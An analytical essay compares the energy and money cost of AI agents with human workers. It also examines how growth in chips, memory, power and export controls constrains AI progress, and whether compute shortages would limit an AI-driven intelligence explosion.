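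Astra's advantage over the brain could easily disappear, though its advantage over the whole body is safer. Another analyst considered a range in which a reread token takes between 1% and 25% of the energy of a fresh one, which puts the total between 61 and 124 Wh. If Astra needs twice as much energy for every kind of token, it loses its advantage over the brain. The choice of model matters even more. At the same energy per token, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would have used about 520 Wh per problem, more than three times the brain's energy, and it solved 46 problems.

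There is also a case for counting only the extra energy the physicist uses to think hard. That is about 5% of what the brain uses at rest, or 8 Wh over the day, which is about a tenth of what the machine uses.

The machine's 85 Wh leaves out the energy used to train the model, make the chips, and run the small computer that executed the agent's code. It also leaves out idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, which made up 10% of Google's figure for a chat prompt. The physicist's 800 Wh leaves out the energy used to grow, transport and cook food, run the office, and provide years of schooling. A desktop computer drawing 50 watts over an eight-hour day would add 400 Wh, more than the brain uses in that time. In both cases, somebody still has to think of the problem and check the answer.

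The costs in money are much further apart. At the US household price of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bahi uses, 85 Wh costs 1.4 cents, less than 1% of what OpenAI charged. An eight-hour day at the US federal minimum wage costs $58, or 25 times the price of Astra's answer, and theoretical physicists earn more than that. The agents didn't take longer than an eight-hour day either, since Chandra and colleagues stopped most tasks at that point.

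Cheaper models weren't necessarily better value. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $37.42 for the whole set and solved 27 problems, or $1.39 per correct answer, compared with $2.37 for Astra. But a physicist who didn't already know the answers would have to work out which 23 were wrong, and that could take days.

### Whether to count training

Astra also solved 46 problems without web search. Chandra and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The model acquired in training what the physicist learned over many years of education.

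In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Altman compared the energy used to train AI models with the energy used to train people. According to Futurism, he called it "unfair" to compare the energy used to train a model with what a person uses to answer a single question. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* quotes him as saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", by which he meant about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Tom's Hardware reports that he counted human evolution too.

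His argument would raise the physicist's daily total from 0.8 to 2.8 kilowatt-hours. A body that uses 100 watts for 20 years needs 17.5 megawatt-hours (slightly too high, since children use less), which adds 2 kilowatt-hours to each day of a career of 8,800 working days.

An H100 chip performs at most 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to raise nearly 3,000 people to the age of 20. Cooling, earlier experiments and failed runs would add to the total energy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

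But the training energy is spread over the work of every copy of the model. If the copies together do a million tasks like the physics problems before the developer retires the model, training adds 50 kilowatt-hours to each task, and the physicist uses far less energy. If they do a billion, training adds only 50 watt-hours to each. The model and the physicist use the same energy per task at about 18 million tasks. Popular models probably do far more work than that, although much of it consists of smaller jobs. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024.

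So Altman is right that a comparison shouldn't include the machine's training and leave out the person's. It is harder to justify counting the energy used by evolution only against people, because the models learned from text that people wrote and so benefited from human evolution too. His argument also doesn't help answer the question that usually prompts it, how much electricity AI adds to the world's demand. The physicist still eats when a machine takes over the calculation, so all the energy the machine uses, including for training, is extra.

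### Bigger jobs

The largest software project with a published AI bill is GitHub's rewrite of the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust code and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work, with support from a team. He estimated that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and that without agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two.

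GitHub didn't publish an estimate of what the rewrite would have cost without AI. A team of six, at $200,000 per person per year, would have cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million over one to two years, which is 10 to 20 times the AI bill. The real ratio is probably lower, because Toub's figures don't include his colleagues' time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions human review and 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for checking). A rewrite also suits AI unusually well, because the old program specifies what the new one has to do.

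The result is probably the opposite for energy. If GitHub's tokens took as much energy per dollar as those in the physics test, $120,000 worth would have used between 4 megawatt-hours (at Astra's ratio) and 13 (at Opus's). Six people working 1,800 hours a year at 100 watts each use about 1.1 megawatt-hours in one year and 2.2 in two. The machines may have used several times as much energy as the programmers' bodies would have, but the electricity would have cost at most about $2,200, too little to matter much to a company that wanted the software.

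These are single projects, but the evaluation organisation METR measures AI models across many tasks, by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that the model should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

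The 27 hours is how long a person takes, and the model may need much more or much less time. A person's body uses 2.7 kilowatt-hours in that time. A model that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts per success, so it uses less energy only if each attempt takes under 1.35 kilowatt-hours, the energy of nine of Bahi's typical agent tasks. Somebody also has to identify the failures. This costs almost nothing if a program can check the answer, but if an expert has to read several days' worth of work each time, checking could become the main expense.

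The 27-hour horizon is uncertain because METR estimates each task's length from a few people's attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. The speed of improvement is more certain, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

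A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may exist because Naam estimated the horizons from a general index of test scores, or because some of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone. But real work is often less clearly specified than a test, and if the horizons were even a few times too long, the cost comparison would change considerably.

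### Robots

Physical work is a harder test of hardware because a robot has to carry its power supply and respond before the situation changes. One Rubin GPU at full power would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour robot battery in 67 minutes, even if the motors used no power, while a 20-watt brain could run on the same battery for 100 hours.

The robot can save its battery by sending the computation to a data centre, but this takes time. A signal needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which is short compared with a large model's response time. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 10.4 milliseconds per token, so a 20-token instruction takes about 0.2 seconds, in which a dropped part falls 20 centimetres. This delay prevents the most capable models from directly controlling every movement, but the robot can still do physical work if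 a small, fast controller on board handles balance and grip while a larger model selects the next action.

Robots already do some useful jobs within these limits. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate is good for a robot but may be too low for a factory. A robot that handled a part every 30 seconds would fail about five times an hour, and a worker would have to be nearby to correct the failures.

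General-purpose language models are less reliable at this. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation also leaves out flat batteries and worn joints. The case that hardware still limits machines is therefore stronger if AGI must do physical work than if it must do only intellectual work.

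### How much of the progress came from hardware

Models became this capable partly because developers used more computing power and partly because they found better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in ability in recent years. His main evidence is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that were ahead of all others when they came out, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than ten times what GPT-4 took, which was about 10²⁵.

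*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. But the word "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Over the three years from GPT-4 to the models of 2026, that compounds to a gain of about 216 times, compared with at most ten times from extra computing. Algorithms therefore contributed about 2.3 of the 3.3 orders of magnitude of total gain, or about 70%. At the threefold yearly rate that Alexander used when he revisited Cotra's forecast, they contributed about 60%. Both percentages are for a model at 10²⁶ operations,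 and the share is higher for models with fewer operations.

The energy needed to run models also fell much faster than chips improved. Google reported that the energy used by its typical text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Chips were becoming about 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, so other changes, such as smaller models, better software and fuller batches, account for a factor of more than 20.

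Hardware still matters. The training figure leaves out the computing a model uses when it works on a problem, and Astra used about 750,000 tokens for each physics calculation, most of them from rereading earlier text. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithms would probably have improved more slowly if developers had been limited to 2023 chips. Kaplan still thinks computing may be the most important resource for AI research.

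### Abilities that machines don't have yet

Cost per task is known only for tasks that a machine can finish. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful, so the cost per useful test can't be calculated. We can't predict from falling prices for coding and calculation when models will design useful tests, or what one would then cost.

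Progress on short tasks doesn't reliably predict progress on long ones either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Even if the time horizon keeps doubling, some doublings may therefore be much harder than others.

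Chandra and colleagues report a similar gap in physics. By October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in the field, although they could calculate at least as well as the best human experts. Chandra and colleagues found that agents were poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier version of a problem when the original was too hard. The gap may not last, since agents have already solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

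It is also unclear whether better hardware would close the gap. No agent solved the last of the 50 physics problems, even though Chandra and colleagues set no limit on tokens or spending, so a bigger budget for the same models probably would not have helped. The failed attempts don't show whether a model trained with ten times the computing power would have solved the problem, or whether the solution required a better training method on the same chips.

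## Growth in hardware supply and its effect on AI research

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so a single doubling took nearly two million, whereas the record for computing power at one data centre doubles every seven months. Most of the limits on machines can be raised within years if someone pays for it, but some take longer than others, and a shortage of chips could slow the research that improves AI.

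### How fast the budget grows

The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's data or are derived from it. The rows for packaging and memory compare 2025 with 2024, and the other rows show trends over longer periods.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar spent on AI chips | 2.5 times the level of early 2023 (end of 2025) | 1.5× | 20 months |
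| Computing in the AI chips sold each quarter | about $60 billion worth of chips (end of 2025) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing at the largest site | 1.475 million H100 equivalents (November 2026) | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Power at the largest site | 1,246 MW (November 2026) | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Advanced packaging capacity | about 70,000 wafers a month (end of 2025) | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Sales of high-bandwidth memory | $35 billion (2025) | 1.9× | 13 months |
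| Anthropic's spending on computing | nearly $10 billion a quarter (third quarter of 2026) | 4× | 6 months |

Computing per dollar improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over the market. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent 56% more on AI chips than a year earlier and got 2.8 times as much computing, because each dollar bought about 80% more. These figures are averages based on peak speeds, and individual chips differ widely. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's profit.

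The amount of computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the data. Measuring raw computing capacity in FLOP/s also understates the recent gains. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, which have both improved quickly in the newest generations.

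Computing at the largest site has grown about 1.4 times as fast each year as its power supply, a ratio close to the yearly improvement in chips' energy efficiency. So most of the growth came from building bigger sites rather than from better chips.

A handful of companies pay for most of this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and now spends at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 20% in four years, so the growth has to slow at some point. In June, Epoch also found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash their businesses bring in, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. But an August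 study of Anthropic's building plans concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### The scarcest input

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging step that joins them. The processor comes from the same factories that make the best phone and computer chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers.

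AI companies can get more processors by outbidding phone makers. But they already buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging, so getting more of either requires new factories.

The Taiwanese company TSMC expanded packaging from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but higher prices probably account for part of the increase. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls HBM perhaps the most binding constraint on production in late 2025. It quotes a Micron executive who called the gap between supply and demand the most significant he had seen in 25 years.

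Memory is probably still the scarcest input in late 2026. The shares above are a year old, but memory prices surged during 2026, and in May Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If memory is the scarcest input, it limits how many chips the industry can make as well as how fast each chip runs. Individual sites can have other problems, such as plenty of chips but no grid connection.

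### A forecast for 2030, two years on

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered four constraints: power, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run. The study concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. According to The Decoder, the study found that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

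The hardware is ahead of that schedule. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from that level would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. At that rate, a training run at the end of 2026 would take about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Colossus 2 data centre, at 40% utilisation, could perform more than twice that much computation in three months.

The 2024 study has been right about what is feasible, but developers don't seem to have used the hardware that way. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in 2026, and most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations. Some larger runs may be secret. But *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs make up less than a quarter of what OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend on computing for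 research and development. The rest includes experiments, dead ends and models that the companies never release.

A second forecast, from April 2025, was too cautious about hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. From this, Epoch projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If power keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site will reach 9 gigawatts in the spring of 2029, about a year earlier than projected.

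Construction plans suggest slower growth than that. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5.3 million by then. Plans can change, though, and some may not be public yet.

Growth may also slow because bigger projects take longer to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. xAI finished the first Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but a cluster of that size typically takes one to two years, and a site that draws more than a gigawatt usually takes several. If developers wait longer for each new site, growth slows even when each site is as big a step as the last. The essay projected that Hyperion, one of its examples, would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's current projection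 is about two years earlier.

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computing will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, repeating the increase of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Developers would also run out of natural text to train on at about the time the slowdown begins. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that growth will probably continue to the end of the decade. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The two forecasts mostly cover different years, so both could be right.

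### Does electricity bind?

US electricity generation hasn't grown in decades, and Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connections has held AI companies back. If current trends continue, US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025. A single training run could need 10 gigawatts, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7.

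AI data centres are also difficult to supply with electricity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, their servers' load repeatedly swings by more than half of the rated capacity within a second. Some of the new equipment for these sites depends on inputs from a few producers, notably in China.

The main argument against electricity as a limit is that it costs little compared with the chips. At 2023 prices, an H100 used for five years cost $500 a month, and its electricity cost $50. Tripling the price of power would raise the total cost by only 18%. Leaving the chip idle for a month wastes as much money as ten months of electricity, so it makes sense to pay a lot for power that arrives sooner.

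Many AI companies have installed gas turbines at their data centres, and xAI used this approach to start a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Ostrovsky thinks US power supply will probably keep up with demand. He adds that the grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. He notes, however, that they would already do this if it were easy. Training across several sites would get around the limits of any one power plant.

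So far, electricity seems to affect where and when companies build more than how much they build. The largest site's power capacity has kept doubling every ten months despite the shortage of grid connections. But however much companies pay, they can't get turbines and transformers faster than factories make them, and 100 gigawatts would be a large increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power needed by all the AI chips it tracks at over 10 gigawatts, and its *AI Chip Sales* explains that a whole site draws about twice as much power as its chips.

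### Export controls as an experiment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are close to a natural experiment on what happens when capable researchers have too little hardware.

China has a large shortage of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

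The small gap between the countries is compatible with hardware mattering a great deal, because a sevenfold shortage needn't cause a longer delay. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, a developer with a seventh of the computing power would reach any given level about ten months later.

The experiment is also imperfect because Chinese companies found ways around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres, or benefit from other developers' computing through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

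Moonshot AI may have used both methods for Kimi K3, a model that alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused the company of using restricted chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

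A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets chip rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced it as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping what it calls "super intelligence" chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, with an exception for American companies there.

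"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. A Rubin GPU scores about 140,000, so 86 are enough. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by spreading its work over many small linked sites.

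The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new rule could delay the release into 2027, though one source said that better American defences against distillation had already contributed to the delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both limits on computing and defences against distillation.

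Moonshot's estimate would follow if foreign data centres supplied half its computing and each release needed a fixed amount. But it is a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, so the effects should become clearer from February 2027.

Z.ai is also an example of how researchers respond to a shortage of chips. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion because of a new design. If so, better ideas made up for some of the missing hardware. However, the company has an obvious reason to make this claim, and nobody knows how many such ideas remain to be found.

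### How far away the ceilings are

In March 2025, Forethought published a research note by Tom Davidson on how far AI's inputs could grow. It gives separate ceilings for three ways to raise effective compute.

| Source of growth | Room for improvement | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | about 6 | the Landauer limit |
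| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, 14 with all the sun's energy | energy supply |

The production figure comes from multiplying two factors. Davidson estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and supposed that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, a little over five orders of magnitude. AI's share of electricity has probably grown to 0.5 to 1% since then, so part of the 100-fold growth has already happened.

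The three ceilings together allow about 23 orders of magnitude of improvement on Earth, and more than half of that comes from software. Software is also the only one of the three that could improve rapidly without new factories. Davidson considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software speeds up the next round of improvements.

The software ceiling is also the least certain. Davidson reaches it in five steps:

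1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, human learning is 10⁵ times as efficient as GPT-6's training.
4. The brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they could learn from much better material, and evolution searched blindly. Davidson and Houlden estimate that such improvements would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
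5. The total is 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

The second step has already proved wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and its training can't have taken close to 10²⁹ FLOP, since even Colossus 2 would need 13 months at its full 8-bit peak to do that. If a leading model takes 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, the gap in the third step shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The middle estimate then falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 9, which leaves a thousand times less room.

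The other steps are shaky too. The 10²⁴ figure depends on the brain being equivalent to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's range would move it by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The third step relies on the finished model being equal to a person, which is true only for some tasks. The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in the fourth step are a judgement that nobody can check yet. Forethought says that the note is rough and that it is less confident in the note's methods and conclusions.

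Even the lower figure, nine orders of magnitude, leaves room for many years of progress. It would last about 19 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and about 12 years if they became six times as efficient. For the next few years, this limit matters less than whether AI researchers could keep finding improvements without more chips.

### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

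Suppose an AI company develops a model that can do everything its human researchers do. The company could run a huge number of copies and have far more ideas than before. But testing an idea usually requires training a model with it, and the company still has the same number of chips. If the copies spend most of their time waiting for results, progress won't speed up much.

Economists study this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

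Research output = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing available for research, L is the research labour (human or artificial), and γ sets the weight of computing. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing stays fixed, extra labour can raise output without limit only if σ is at least 1.

Take an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights. Both kinds of exponent then become −1, and the formula simplifies to:

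Research output = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

When computing (K) and labour (L) are both 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour with the same computing raises output to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. With unlimited labour, the second term falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

| Research labour, with computing fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
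| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The columns barely differ at first but later diverge enormously, so a company that has only doubled its staff would find it hard to tell which column describes it.

An elasticity below 1 can still allow large gains. With equal weights, the maximum gain is 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. Even doubling the pace of progress could be a big change. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, they would instead become nine times as efficient, at least until new ideas became harder to find.

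*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this function inside a model of AI improving itself. In the model, how fast algorithms improve depends on research output and on whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more copies of the AI researcher, which increases L.

If σ is above 1, growth can explode even when ideas become somewhat harder to find, as long as extra research effort speeds up progress enough. If σ is below 1, research output has an upper limit no matter how many copies there are, and growth explodes only if discoveries make further proportional improvements easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

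One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily computing can substitute for researchers, the more companies should have responded by increasing the computing used per researcher. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this measure, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

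Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, in which case the number of such experiments matters more than the raw amount of computing. Experiments then become more expensive even as computing becomes cheaper. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs use 100 times as much of it, each experiment costs ten times as much. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

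The same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They think the data are better for the first estimate, but if its assumptions were right, accounting for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't have changed the answer.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to set research computing at a third of training computing for every company and year. An error in this ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may have changed. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. The staff numbers also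 include people who don't do research, and many of the salaries are estimates from sources such as job adverts.

Newer evidence suggests that the ratio was wrong, at least for recent years. If final training takes less than a quarter of research and development computing, as Ostrovsky reports, everything else takes more than three times as much as final training, a ratio over nine times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. The definitions may differ, since the press report could have counted unsuccessful training runs as training. But heavy spending on experiments doesn't reveal the elasticity, because a company would buy a lot of computing if it were a cheap substitute for staff, and also if staff could do nothing without it.

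How much research a given supply of chips allows depends heavily on how small an experiment can be. If results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing carry over to the largest ones, a company can run 1,000 small experiments with the computing needed for one large one. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor fixed. AI researchers who learned to extrapolate from experiments ten times smaller would gain as much as they would from ten times as many chips. But this may have a limit, because methods that work well in small models sometimes work badly in large ones.

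Two papers extend the theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages that could weaken the link between better AI and faster research, including shortages of computing for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers, and of human labour for any work that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. In its model, research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. The paper cites Whitfill and Wu on how a lack of computing for experiments could also slow progress, but leaves that out of the model.

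The worst case in these models also assumes a fixed amount of computing, which is realistic for a few months at most. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could buy or rent some of the rest. In the worked example with unlimited labour, research output is always twice the computing available. If a company's research computing grew from 1 to 2.5 in a year, its output would rise from 2 to 5. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, AI researchers would keep speeding up, but only as fast as their company could add chips.

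## Forecasts that hardware will prevent AGI

Some researchers expect hardware limits to prevent AGI, not just delay it. They argue that chips have almost stopped improving, that a superintelligence would need more electricity than any country can generate, or that running an AGI would cost far more than hiring a person. These forecasts date from 2015 to 2025, so events have already tested some of the claims behind them.

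### Why Dettmers thinks progress will stop

Tim Dettmers works on running neural networks with less hardware, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. In his December 2025 essay, Dettmers gives AI one or two more years of growth. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A computer has to bring pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help much less with moving data, so movement comes to dominate the cost.
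2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. If one improvement takes ten times as much computing as the last, the next takes ten times as much again.
3. While chips improved exponentially, developers could keep making progress at a roughly steady cost.
4. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and numbers with 16, 8 and finally 4 bits.
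5. Better connections between the chips in a rack will bring further gains, but only until 2026 or 2027.
6. After that, each improvement costs exponentially more, and soon nobody can build the hardware for it.

Dettmers doesn't think AI could get around hardware limits by improving itself. He considers the transformer, the network design behind most language models, close to the physical optimum, and he expects new ideas in a crowded field to be mostly refinements of old ones. He argues that a superintelligence would also have to wait for manufacturers to develop better computer memory. He compares this to human intelligence, which he believes has already reached an energy limit, though the evidence from calories and pregnancy is disputed.

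Measurements of chips support the first step of the argument, and AI models do tend to need many times more computing for each similar gain. But the last step follows only if nothing else grows exponentially in place of chip performance, and algorithms have been improving exponentially. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, more computing per dollar for about 1.5, and higher spending for the rest.

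At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about 12 months. If chips stopped improving and everything else continued, it would take 14 months. If spending stopped growing as well, better algorithms alone would take about 25 months, or longer if researchers ran short of chips for experiments. An end to chip progress would therefore slow AI down but wouldn't stop it. Dettmers's conclusion depends on algorithms ceasing to improve at about the same time, and he offers much less evidence for that than for the limits on chips.

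### Have GPUs stopped improving?

The claim about 2018 is easy to check. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) compares three generations of NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems, with prices in 2023 dollars.

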